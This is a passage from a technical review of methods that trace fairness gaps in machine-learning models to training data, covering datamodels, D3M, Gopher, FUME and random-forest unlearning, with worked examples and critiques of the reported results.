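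The method treats the importance of a set as the sum of its members' scores. Bhatt and colleagues say this follows from linearity for Shapley values, but linearity is about adding measures, not the scores of training points. In the earlier example, a batch of 6 has a share of 0.5, yet removing it has no effect.

For other scores, they checked how closely the sum over a set of records matched the effect on unfairness of removing the whole set. On the law school data, the sums remained accurate as the sets grew. On Adult, sums of scores from retraining without each record also remained accurate, but sums of influence estimates were accurate only for small sets. Removal effects on fairness can therefore be nearly additive in practice, at least for logistic regression and sets like those tested.

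The scoring methods gave different counts of harmful records. On Adult, retraining without each record identified 87 and influence functions identified 428. On the law school data, retraining identified more, with 158 against 72 for influence functions. When Bhatt and colleagues recalculated the influence scores after every deletion on COMPAS, they found no harmful records after the second deletion, although a single round of scoring had identified 598. The count from one round of scoring is therefore a poor guide to how many records to delete.

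### Predicting the result of training with a linear formula

A *datamodel* predicts the result of training from a list of the records in the training set, without looking at their contents. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, mostly use a linear one,

g(S) = θ₀ + Σ_{i ∈ S} θᵢ,

with a separate set of coefficients for each target, such as a test image. To estimate the coefficients, they trained networks on random subsets, recorded each network's output for the target, and fitted a regression that favours coefficients of zero. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, they trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data. They could use the same networks for every target. On new random subsets, the datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the networks' average outputs.

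The coefficients also helped with non-random deletions. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images (0.4% of the data) chosen using the coefficients was enough to make the network misclassify the test image. An additive formula can therefore find small, influential sets of training images, even though training a neural network is not additive.

The output in these experiments is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. Ilyas and colleagues don't just record whether the prediction is right, because that discards information about confidence and does not suit linear regression. To find each training point's share of a gap between two groups' average outputs, one can average that point's coefficients over the targets in each group and subtract one average from the other. A gap in yes-or-no approvals would be harder to fit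 with linear regression.

### What a linear fit leaves out

In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) calculate the error of the best linear datamodel. They assume that each record enters the training set independently with probability p. They then use harmonic analysis to write the result of training as a constant, plus a term for each record, a term for each pair, and so on up to the whole dataset. With suitable scaling, these terms are uncorrelated. The best linear datamodel keeps the constant and the single-record terms, so its mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients of all the other terms.

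For the two batches of 6 and p = ½, let xᵢ be 1 if batch i is present and −1 if it is absent. The gap is exactly

¾ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ − ¼x₁x₂.

The linear datamodel drops the last term.

| Batches present | Actual gap | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |

The predicted gap with both batches is impossible, since a demographic parity gap cannot exceed 1. The mean squared error is (¼)² = 0.0625, a third of the variance of the gap. Each batch's coefficient is the average effect of including it, which is 0.5, the same as its Shapley value. If each batch is instead included with probability p = 0.9, the other batch is usually present, so the coefficient falls to 0.1. This is a better estimate of the effect of removing one batch, which is zero, but a worse estimate of the effect of removing both.

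Saunshi and colleagues also show how to estimate the error without fitting a datamodel. Train models on pairs of partly overlapping training sets, and compare their outputs. If h is the average product of the two outputs divided by the average squared output, and ρ measures the overlap beyond what chance would produce, then

(error of the best linear fit) / (average squared output) ≤ (1 − h) / (1 − ρ²).

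This approach does not need more models as the number of training records grows. In a test on 1,000 images, h was above 0.9 for about 44% of them. When ρ is small, an h above 0.9 limits the error to about 10% of the average squared output. But that average includes the constant term, so an output that hardly depends on the training data will always appear to fit well. In the two-batch example, the linear fit leaves out only 8% of the average squared gap but a third of the gap's variation.

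Linear fits were good when the model was confidently right or wrong, but worse for images close to the decision boundary. This is a problem for demographic parity, because approval rates change only when someone crosses the boundary. Saunshi and colleagues also describe simple cases in which the summed effects of individual training points differ from the effect of the whole group by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size.

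### Raising accuracy for the worst-served group

Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M), by Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), uses datamodels to improve *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group for which the model is least accurate. In one of their tasks, a network classifies photographs as old or young, and the training data contain too few old women and young men. D3M estimates datamodel coefficients with TRAK, which uses gradients from 100 models instead of training hundreds of thousands. It averages the coefficients over the validation images in each group, then combines these averages with weights proportional to e^loss. If two groups have losses of 1.5 and 0.5, the weights are 73% and 27%. D3M deletes every training record whose combined score is negative, then retrains the model.

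Worst-group accuracy is a minimum over groups, so it is not linear in the predictions. The fixed weights replace it with a linear measure, much as Datascope does with equalized odds. They can become outdated in the same way if another group becomes the worst served.

| Task | Ordinary training | Balancing the groups by discarding data | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in photographs | 56.7% | 68.5% | 75.6% |
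| Hair colour in photographs | 45.9% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Water birds and land birds | 57.9% | 85.5% | 87.2% |
| Relation between two sentences | 67.2% | 67.8% | 76.0% |

For the age task, D3M also deleted 2.4 times fewer records than balancing did. Balancing needs group labels for all the training data, while D3M needs them only for the validation data. GroupDRO, a training method that uses group labels for all the data, did slightly better on hair colour (90.6%) and sentences (77.7%), but much worse on birds (72.5%).

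D3M ranks records by their estimated effect on correct classification, so it is a loss-based method. It works for this kind of unfairness because it calculates the effect on each group separately and gives more weight to the groups with higher loss. It might not reduce a demographic parity gap, which can exist even when the model makes no errors.

### Testing attribution methods with an additive score

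Researchers often use the *linear datamodeling score*, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK in 2023, to compare methods for attributing predictions to training data. To calculate it, they train models on random subsets of the data, usually of a fixed size, and add up the method's scores for the records in each subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the models' actual outputs for a target, averaged over many targets.

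Hu and colleagues object that this assumes group effects are additive. A method could score higher because it is more accurate or because it fits the assumption better, and readers can't tell which from the score.

The two batches of 6 illustrate the objection when the test covers all four combinations of batches instead of subsets of one size. A method that gives each batch 0.5 has a rank correlation of 0.82 with the actual gaps, the highest possible for any pair of additive scores. A method that scores each batch by the effect of removing it correctly gives both a zero, but its sums then never vary, so they have no correlation with the gaps. Even a method that computed the correct gap for every combination could not show this, because the test allows only one number per batch.

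One solution is to keep the retraining and the rank correlation but let each method predict the output for a whole subset in its own way, much as Heo and colleagues did. For fairness debugging, the test should also delete slices instead of random records. A random half of the data usually keeps about half of any large cluster of similar records, so it rarely shows the effect of removing the whole cluster.

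## Searching for training subsets whose removal reduces a gap

Gopher (2022) and FUME (2025) search training data for slices whose removal narrows a fairness gap. Their papers are the main source of the claim about additivity. Both build slices one condition at a time, as Apriori does, and can safely skip slices that are too small. Their other rules for skipping slices are heuristics and can discard the best slice.

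### How Gopher works

Pradhan and colleagues give each slice a score, which they call its interestingness:

score(S) = causal responsibility of S / support of S.

In the lender's earlier example, deleting S removed 60% of the gap, so its causal responsibility was 0.60. If S held 5% of the training data, its score would be 0.60 / 0.05 = 12. Deleting all the data removes the whole gap, so the full dataset scores 1. Deleting a slice that scores below 1 therefore reduces the gap by less per record than deleting all the data.

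Gopher estimates responsibility with second-order influence functions. When it merges two slices, it keeps the merged slice if that slice has enough support and a higher estimated responsibility than both parents. Gopher then sorts the remaining slices by score and selects them in order, skipping any that overlap too much with one already chosen.

The Gopher paper compares its method with a simpler baseline that relies on additivity. The baseline computes each training record's first-order influence on the gap, then fits a decision tree to predict that influence from the record's features. Each node of the tree is a slice of the data, and the baseline returns the nodes whose records have the largest total influence. The table shows how much of the demographic parity gap disappeared after deleting each slice and retraining. The third dataset records people stopped by New York police, and the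 model predicts who was frisked.

| Dataset and model | Gopher's top three (support: reduction) | Baseline's top three (support: reduction) |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit, logistic regression | 5.0%: 55.2%; 6.3%: 35.8%; 5.1%: 14.8% | 6.1%: 32.3%; 5.6%: 33.1%; 12.9%: 8% |
| Adult, neural network | 7.9%: 12.0%; 6.3%: 11.0%; 7.4%: 6.0% | 10.9%: 9.8%; 13.2%: 10.8%; 5.9%: 11% |
| Stop-and-frisk, logistic regression | 16.9%: 25.6%; 13.0%: 13.7%; 7.0%: 8.2% | 13.2%: 27% (first slice only) |

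Gopher's best result is on German Credit, where deleting the training records of women aged 45 and over removes more than half of the gap. Most of these women have favourable labels, so without them the model associates age less strongly with good credit. The slice contains only one of the two groups, so it has no demographic parity gap of its own, but removing it still changes the model's gap. The baseline's result on this dataset depended on which software library fitted the model. With one library its top two slices were consistent with Gopher's, and with the other it found the slices in the table.

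On the other two datasets, Gopher has no clear advantage. The baseline's first stop-and-frisk slice is smaller than Gopher's and removes slightly more of the gap. On Adult, the baseline's third slice is smaller than any of Gopher's and reduces the gap by more per record, although Pradhan and colleagues describe the baseline's slices as larger and less effective. A search that adds up individual influences can therefore find slices about as good as one that accounts for interactions.

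The influence estimates were much less accurate for the neural network on Adult, where they greatly underestimated the true effects. This may explain why Gopher's top three slices don't include the slice of all married people, about 47% of the data, even though deleting it removes almost the entire gap. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the omission to the slice's low score. But a reduction of nearly 100% with 47% support gives a score of about 2.1, while the true reductions for Gopher's three slices give scores of 1.5, 1.8 and 0.8, so the low score probably came from the estimate.

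Gopher took 18 seconds to find the German Credit slices and 56 seconds to find the Adult slices, plus about 1,800 seconds of preparation for the Adult network. Retraining that network once took more than 10 seconds, so Gopher is faster than retraining for each slice if the search tests more than about 190 slices.

### Changing records and finding planted ones

Instead of deleting a slice, Gopher can also look for a single change to all its records that reduces the gap. In German Credit, changing the older women to younger men reduced the gap by 42%, compared with 55.2% for deleting them. For one slice of the stop-and-frisk data, a change reduced the gap by 13.7% and deletion by 8.2%. The altered records are false, so the changes only suggest which features an investigator should check and do not correct the data.

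In one test, Pradhan and colleagues added false records designed to make the model less fair, so they knew which records were to blame. A standard outlier detector found none of them. The researchers then grouped the training data into clusters of similar records and ranked the clusters by estimated influence on the gap. The top two contained almost 70% of the false records. This supports using influence to find bad data, but it does not test Gopher's search, which looks for slices defined by conditions.

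### Random forests that can forget

Influence functions require a model whose loss changes smoothly with its parameters, which rules out random forests. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts records into groups, called leaves, through a series of yes-or-no questions, and predicts from the training labels in the leaf where a record ends up. Surve and Pradhan built FUME for these models. It removes a slice of the training data from the forest, using a method called DaRE-RF, and then measures the gap.

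*Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) presents DaRE-RF, a random forest designed so that deleting a record usually requires rebuilding only small parts of each tree. The top levels of each tree use random questions, which rarely need to change. At each point lower down, DaRE-RF selects the question that best separates the labels and stores counts of records and favourable labels for a limited number of possible questions. Deleting a record lowers the relevant counts by one, and DaRE-RF compares the questions again using the new counts. If another question is now better, it rebuilds everything below that point.

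Suppose eight borrowers reach the same node of a decision tree, and four of them repaid. The tree chooses the split with the lowest Gini index, which is lower when the labels on each side are less mixed. Splitting on savings puts two repayers on one side and the remaining six borrowers on the other, for an index of 0.333. Splitting on age gives two groups of four, one with three repayers and one with a single repayer, for an index of 0.375. The tree therefore splits on savings. Deleting a borrower who is one of the two repayers in the smaller savings group and the only repayer in her age group raises the index for savings to 0.381 and lowers the index for age to 0.214. The tree then splits on age instead and rebuilds the branches below.

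As in the two-batch example, the counts add up over training records, but the choice that depends on them does not.

In tests on 14 datasets, DaRE-RF typically deleted records 100 to 10,000 times faster than retraining and lost less than 1% in predictive performance. FUME deletes 5% to 15% of the data at a time, which probably requires more rebuilding than deleting a single record.

### Which pruning rules are safe

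FUME uses five rules to limit its search. The table separates those that can miss a good slice from those that cannot.

| Rule | Can it miss a better slice that meets the user's limits? |
|---|---|
| Skip contradictory conditions, such as "under 50 and over 70" | No, because no record satisfies them |
| Skip slices below the minimum support, and everything inside them | No, by downward closure |
| Limit the number of conditions | No, because longer slices exceed the user's limit |
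| Do not extend a slice that reduces the gap less than either parent | Yes |
| Do not extend a slice whose removal fails to narrow the gap | Yes |

FUME can also set a maximum support. It does not report slices above the maximum, but it still extends them because smaller slices within them may qualify.

As printed, the last two rules contradict the definition of the score they use. Surve and Pradhan define a slice's contribution as negative when removing the slice narrows the gap, but their rules extend only slices with a positive contribution and prefer higher values. If FUME followed these rules literally, it would look for data whose removal makes the model less fair. Removing the slices it reports does narrow the gap, so the software presumably uses the opposite sign.

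For a measure such as total error, no merged slice could pass the rule about parents, because a slice never contains more total error than either of its parents. Removing a slice can reduce a gap more than removing either parent does, because the parents also contain records whose removal would widen the gap. This can happen even if removal effects are perfectly additive.

The medical spending data that Surve and Pradhan used contain an apparent example. Deleting everyone with a cancer diagnosis, 6.17% of the data, reduced the gap between racial groups by 71.5%. Deleting only those without chronic bronchitis, 5.86% of the data, reduced it by 80.8%. The few people with both diagnoses seem to have made the gap smaller.

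### How the rule can discard the best slice

The next example, which uses invented numbers, shows how the rule about parents can fail. Suppose removal effects add up exactly and three features matter: renting, being unemployed and having no savings.

| Records with | Share of training data | Effect of deleting them on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All three features | 6% | Narrows it by 10 points |
| Exactly two (for each of the three pairs) | 2% | Widens it by 8 points |
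| Exactly one (for each of the three features) | 4% | Narrows it by 9 points |

The slice "renting" contains the people with all three features, two of the groups with exactly two, and one of the groups with exactly one. It holds 14% of the data, and deleting it narrows the gap by 10 − 8 − 8 + 9 = 3 points. "Renting and unemployed" holds 8% and narrows the gap by 10 − 8 = 2 points, less than either parent, so the search does not extend it. The same happens to the other two pairs. The search therefore never tests the people with all three features, although they meet a 5% minimum size and deleting them would narrow the gap by 10 points.

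The result can change if the rule compares reductions per record. Removing "renting" narrows the gap by 0.21 points for each 1% of the data removed, and removing "renting and unemployed" narrows it by 0.25, so the search keeps the pair and goes on to find the best slice. Gopher's paper compares total responsibility in its text, but scores per unit of support in an example in one of its diagrams. FairDebugger, Surve and Pradhan's 2024 version of FUME, offers both options. However, both comparisons can still discard a useful pair. If the 8 and 9 in the table became 9 and 10, the figures per 1% would be 0.14 for "renting" and 0.13 for the pair, so both versions of the rule would discard it.

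With first-order influence estimates, the search can prune safely if it adds up the influences of only those records in a slice whose removal should narrow the gap. No smaller slice inside it can have an estimated reduction larger than this total, so if the total is below the best reduction found so far, the search can skip everything inside the slice. In the example, the total for "renting" would be at least 19 points, so the search would continue. The bound would probably not prune much near the top of the lattice, where slices contain many records with effects in each direction. It also holds only for the estimates, because true removal effects do not add up. Still, a search for fairness gaps can use additivity as long as it sums positive and negative influences separately.

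### How much FUME prunes

Surve and Pradhan report that FUME examined 502 of 873,181 possible slices with three conditions on German Credit, and so pruned 99.94%. The total of 873,181 is too high, because FUME started with 69 single conditions, which can form only 52,394 sets of three. 873,181 is instead the number of ways to pair the 1,322 two-condition slices that FUME had examined. Most such pairs do not share a condition, so merging them would give four conditions instead of three. FUME still pruned about 99% of the 52,394 possible sets.

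| Conditions | "Possible" slices, as reported | Sets that 69 conditions can form | Slices examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 69 | 59 |
| 2 | 2,346 | 2,346 | 1,322 |
| 3 | 873,181 | 52,394 | 502 |
| 4 | 125,751 | 864,501 | 416 |

These totals combine the safe rules with the heuristics, so they do not show how many slices each kind removed. They also do not show whether the heuristics discarded any slices better than those FUME reported. That could be checked on a dataset as small as German Credit. FUME took 131 seconds on it, and at that speed it could test every slice with up to three conditions in an hour or two.

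Gopher's search prunes much less. On German Credit, it started with 29 conditions, which can form 3,654 sets of three, and considered 2,770 of those sets. When sets could contain up to six conditions, it considered 62,955 candidates at the last level and took about 25 minutes.

### Reductions that sum to 468%

Surve and Pradhan ran FUME on five datasets, looking for slices containing 5% to 15% of the training data. The table shows the results for demographic parity. The last two datasets come from a US survey of medical spending and a census survey of incomes in California.

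| Dataset | People | Best slice | Reduction in gap | Range for the top five | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | Overdrawn account, many dependants | 97.8% | 90–98% | 2 minutes |
| Adult | 45,222 | Men with bachelor's degrees | 51.9% | 34–52% | 11 minutes |
| Stop-and-frisk | 72,546 | Women | 100% | 31–100% | 88 minutes |
| Medical spending | 11,081 | Cancer diagnosis, no chronic bronchitis | 80.8% | 71–81% | 40 minutes |
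| California incomes | 139,833 | Private-sector employees working overtime | 27.3% | 12–27% | 144 minutes |

The reductions for the five German Credit slices are 97.79%, 95.58%, 93.38%, 91.17% and 89.91%, which sum to 467.83%, so they cannot be shares of a single total. The slices may overlap, but together they hold at most 39% of the training data. If they did not overlap and their effects on the signed gap added up, deleting all five would reverse the gap and make it 3.7 times as large as before. A reduction of 97.79% is the effect of deleting that slice alone, so it does not mean that the slice caused 97.79% of the gap and everything else caused the remaining 2.21%.

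The lists also contain near-duplicates because FUME, unlike Gopher, does not check for overlap. Four of the five slices in the medical data consist of people with cancer, and three of those slices add a condition that excludes only a few people.

As a baseline, Surve and Pradhan deleted every record of someone in the disadvantaged group with an unfavourable outcome. On German Credit, this removed 14.75% of the data and reduced the gap by 85.5%. On the stop-and-frisk data, it produced a gap eight times as large in the other direction. The disadvantaged group's remaining training records then all have favourable labels, so a model can easily learn to favour that group. Each deletion may push the gap in the desired direction, but together they can push it far past zero. The stop-and-frisk result would score about +7 on FUME's scale, although the 2024 paper states that the score always lies between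 −1 and 1.

Some of the figures for this baseline cannot be right. Surve and Pradhan say that it deleted 44.8% of the stop-and-frisk data, but their dataset summary lists the whole disadvantaged group as 35.9% of that data. For Adult, the corresponding figures are 40.3% and 32.5%.

Surve and Pradhan explain the slices by looking at labels and the features the new model relies on. In the stop-and-frisk data, deleting all women's records eliminates the gap between racial groups. The importance of sex also falls by 100%, because the remaining training data contain only men and the model cannot learn anything from sex. Neither result shows that anything was wrong with the women's records, and the new model has to make predictions about women without having been trained on any.

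The explanation for German Credit is also weak. In the best slice, 70% of the advantaged group and 57% of the disadvantaged group have favourable labels, a difference of 13 points, compared with 10.2 in the whole dataset. If the slice has the same mix of the two groups as the dataset, deleting it lowers the difference in the remaining labels only to about 10.1 points. Yet deleting it reduces the model's gap by 97.8%. In the second slice, the difference in labels is only 8.1 points, so deleting it would probably widen the difference in the remaining data slightly, but the model's gap falls by 95.6%.

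### Few test cases and many candidates

The small test set may explain these results. The supports of the German Credit slices are multiples of 1/800, which implies 800 training records and 200 people in the test set. About 82 of the 200 would be in the disadvantaged group, so the gap of about 10 points in Surve and Pradhan's introductory example would amount to about eight decisions about people in that group. Removing a slice can therefore eliminate almost the entire gap by changing very few predictions.

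The original gap is also uncertain. With groups of 118 and 82, the standard error of the difference in approval rates is about 5 or 6 points, so a gap of 10 points is only about two standard errors from zero. When two models are tested on the same people, the difference between their gaps is less noisy because most of their predictions are the same, but it still depends on a few people near the threshold.

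The model does not seem to be very accurate either. Almost all the changes in accuracy that Surve and Pradhan (2024) report for German Credit are multiples of 1/146. This fits a model that classifies 146 of the 200 people correctly, rather than the 91% in their example. Its accuracy would then be 73%, barely better than that of approving everyone.

Both systems use the same test data to choose the best of many slices and to measure how much removing them reduces the gap. Suppose that deleting slices changed a 10-point gap at random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. Out of 1,000 slices, about 22 would bring the gap to within 1 point of zero by chance, so the top five could all show reductions above 90%. The Gopher paper checks the reductions by retraining the model, which corrects errors in the influence estimates but not this selection effect. Choosing slices on one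 set of people and measuring the reductions on another would correct it.

Chance would also help explain why the best reductions tend to be smaller on larger datasets, because larger datasets have larger test sets, where chance reductions are smaller. Surve and Pradhan argue instead that a small fraction of a very large dataset is unlikely to be responsible for much of the bias. But they search for slices with 5% to 15% of the data in every dataset, so the fraction does not shrink as the datasets grow. The main exception to the trend is the slice of women in the stop-and-frisk data, where chance is a less likely explanation.

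Other results from that dataset look unstable. In the 2024 paper, deleting everyone whom the police described as light in weight, 7.81% of the data, reduced the predictive parity gap by 42%. When those in this group who were carrying a suspicious object, at most about 180 people, were kept in the data, the reduction rose to 87%. Those few people may have a very large effect, but the result might also change if the forest were retrained.

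The best slices also depend on the measure. For German Credit, the 2024 paper lists five slices each for demographic parity, predictive parity and equalized odds, and no slice appears on more than one list. The best slice for predictive parity reduces the gap by only 25%, while each of the five for equalized odds reduces it by 100%. On the stop-and-frisk data, deleting the records of women eliminates the gap on all three measures. Because the measures capture different things, they should sometimes lead to different records, but chance would also produce lists with little in common.

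### What exact unlearning means

Surve and Pradhan's FUME paper says that DaRE-RF is exact and gives the same model as retraining, but also that its estimates differ from retraining by up to 25% for slices containing 5% to 15% of the data. The two statements are compatible because training a random forest involves chance. Brophy and Lowd define exact unlearning to mean that each possible forest is as likely after unlearning as after retraining, so an unlearned forest and a retrained one can still make different predictions. Surve and Pradhan quote this definition but apply it to approximate unlearning.

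The estimates were tested on 1,000 random subsets and 1,000 slices of German Credit, and most were close to the results of retraining. For medium-sized slices, the 2024 paper gives differences of −25% to 25%. Random variation between forests would produce errors in both directions, but these errors are too large to support a ranking of slices whose reductions range from 90% to 98%. Repeating each removal with several forests and averaging the gaps would make the ranking more reliable, but it would multiply the run time, which is already more than two hours for the largest dataset.

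### Later work on forgetting and relabelling

Recent studies avoid the search by starting with bias that researchers have already identified and using unlearning to reduce it. In *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Aylapuram (2025) removed the influence of biased samples or features from image models. Demographic parity improved by up to 97% for a smile-detection model with gender bias and by up to 30% for a model trained on images with artificial patches.

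Removing one group's influence can harm another group. Haruna (2026), in *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, tested three ways of making CLIP, a model that matches images with text, forget a demographic group. When it forgot young women, its performance shifted to older women at every model size tested. The bias moved mainly between groups of the same gender. These methods do not delete training records and retrain the model, but the result suggests checking other gaps when using tools like Gopher and FUME, which measure one gap between two groups. Removing a slice of training data might close the gap between men and women but open another between younger and older women.

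*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) studies how biased labels affect a network's predictions by constructing alternative versions of the training data. This is closer to Gopher's changes to records than to its deletions, and it suits cases where the people belong in the dataset but their recorded outcomes may be wrong.
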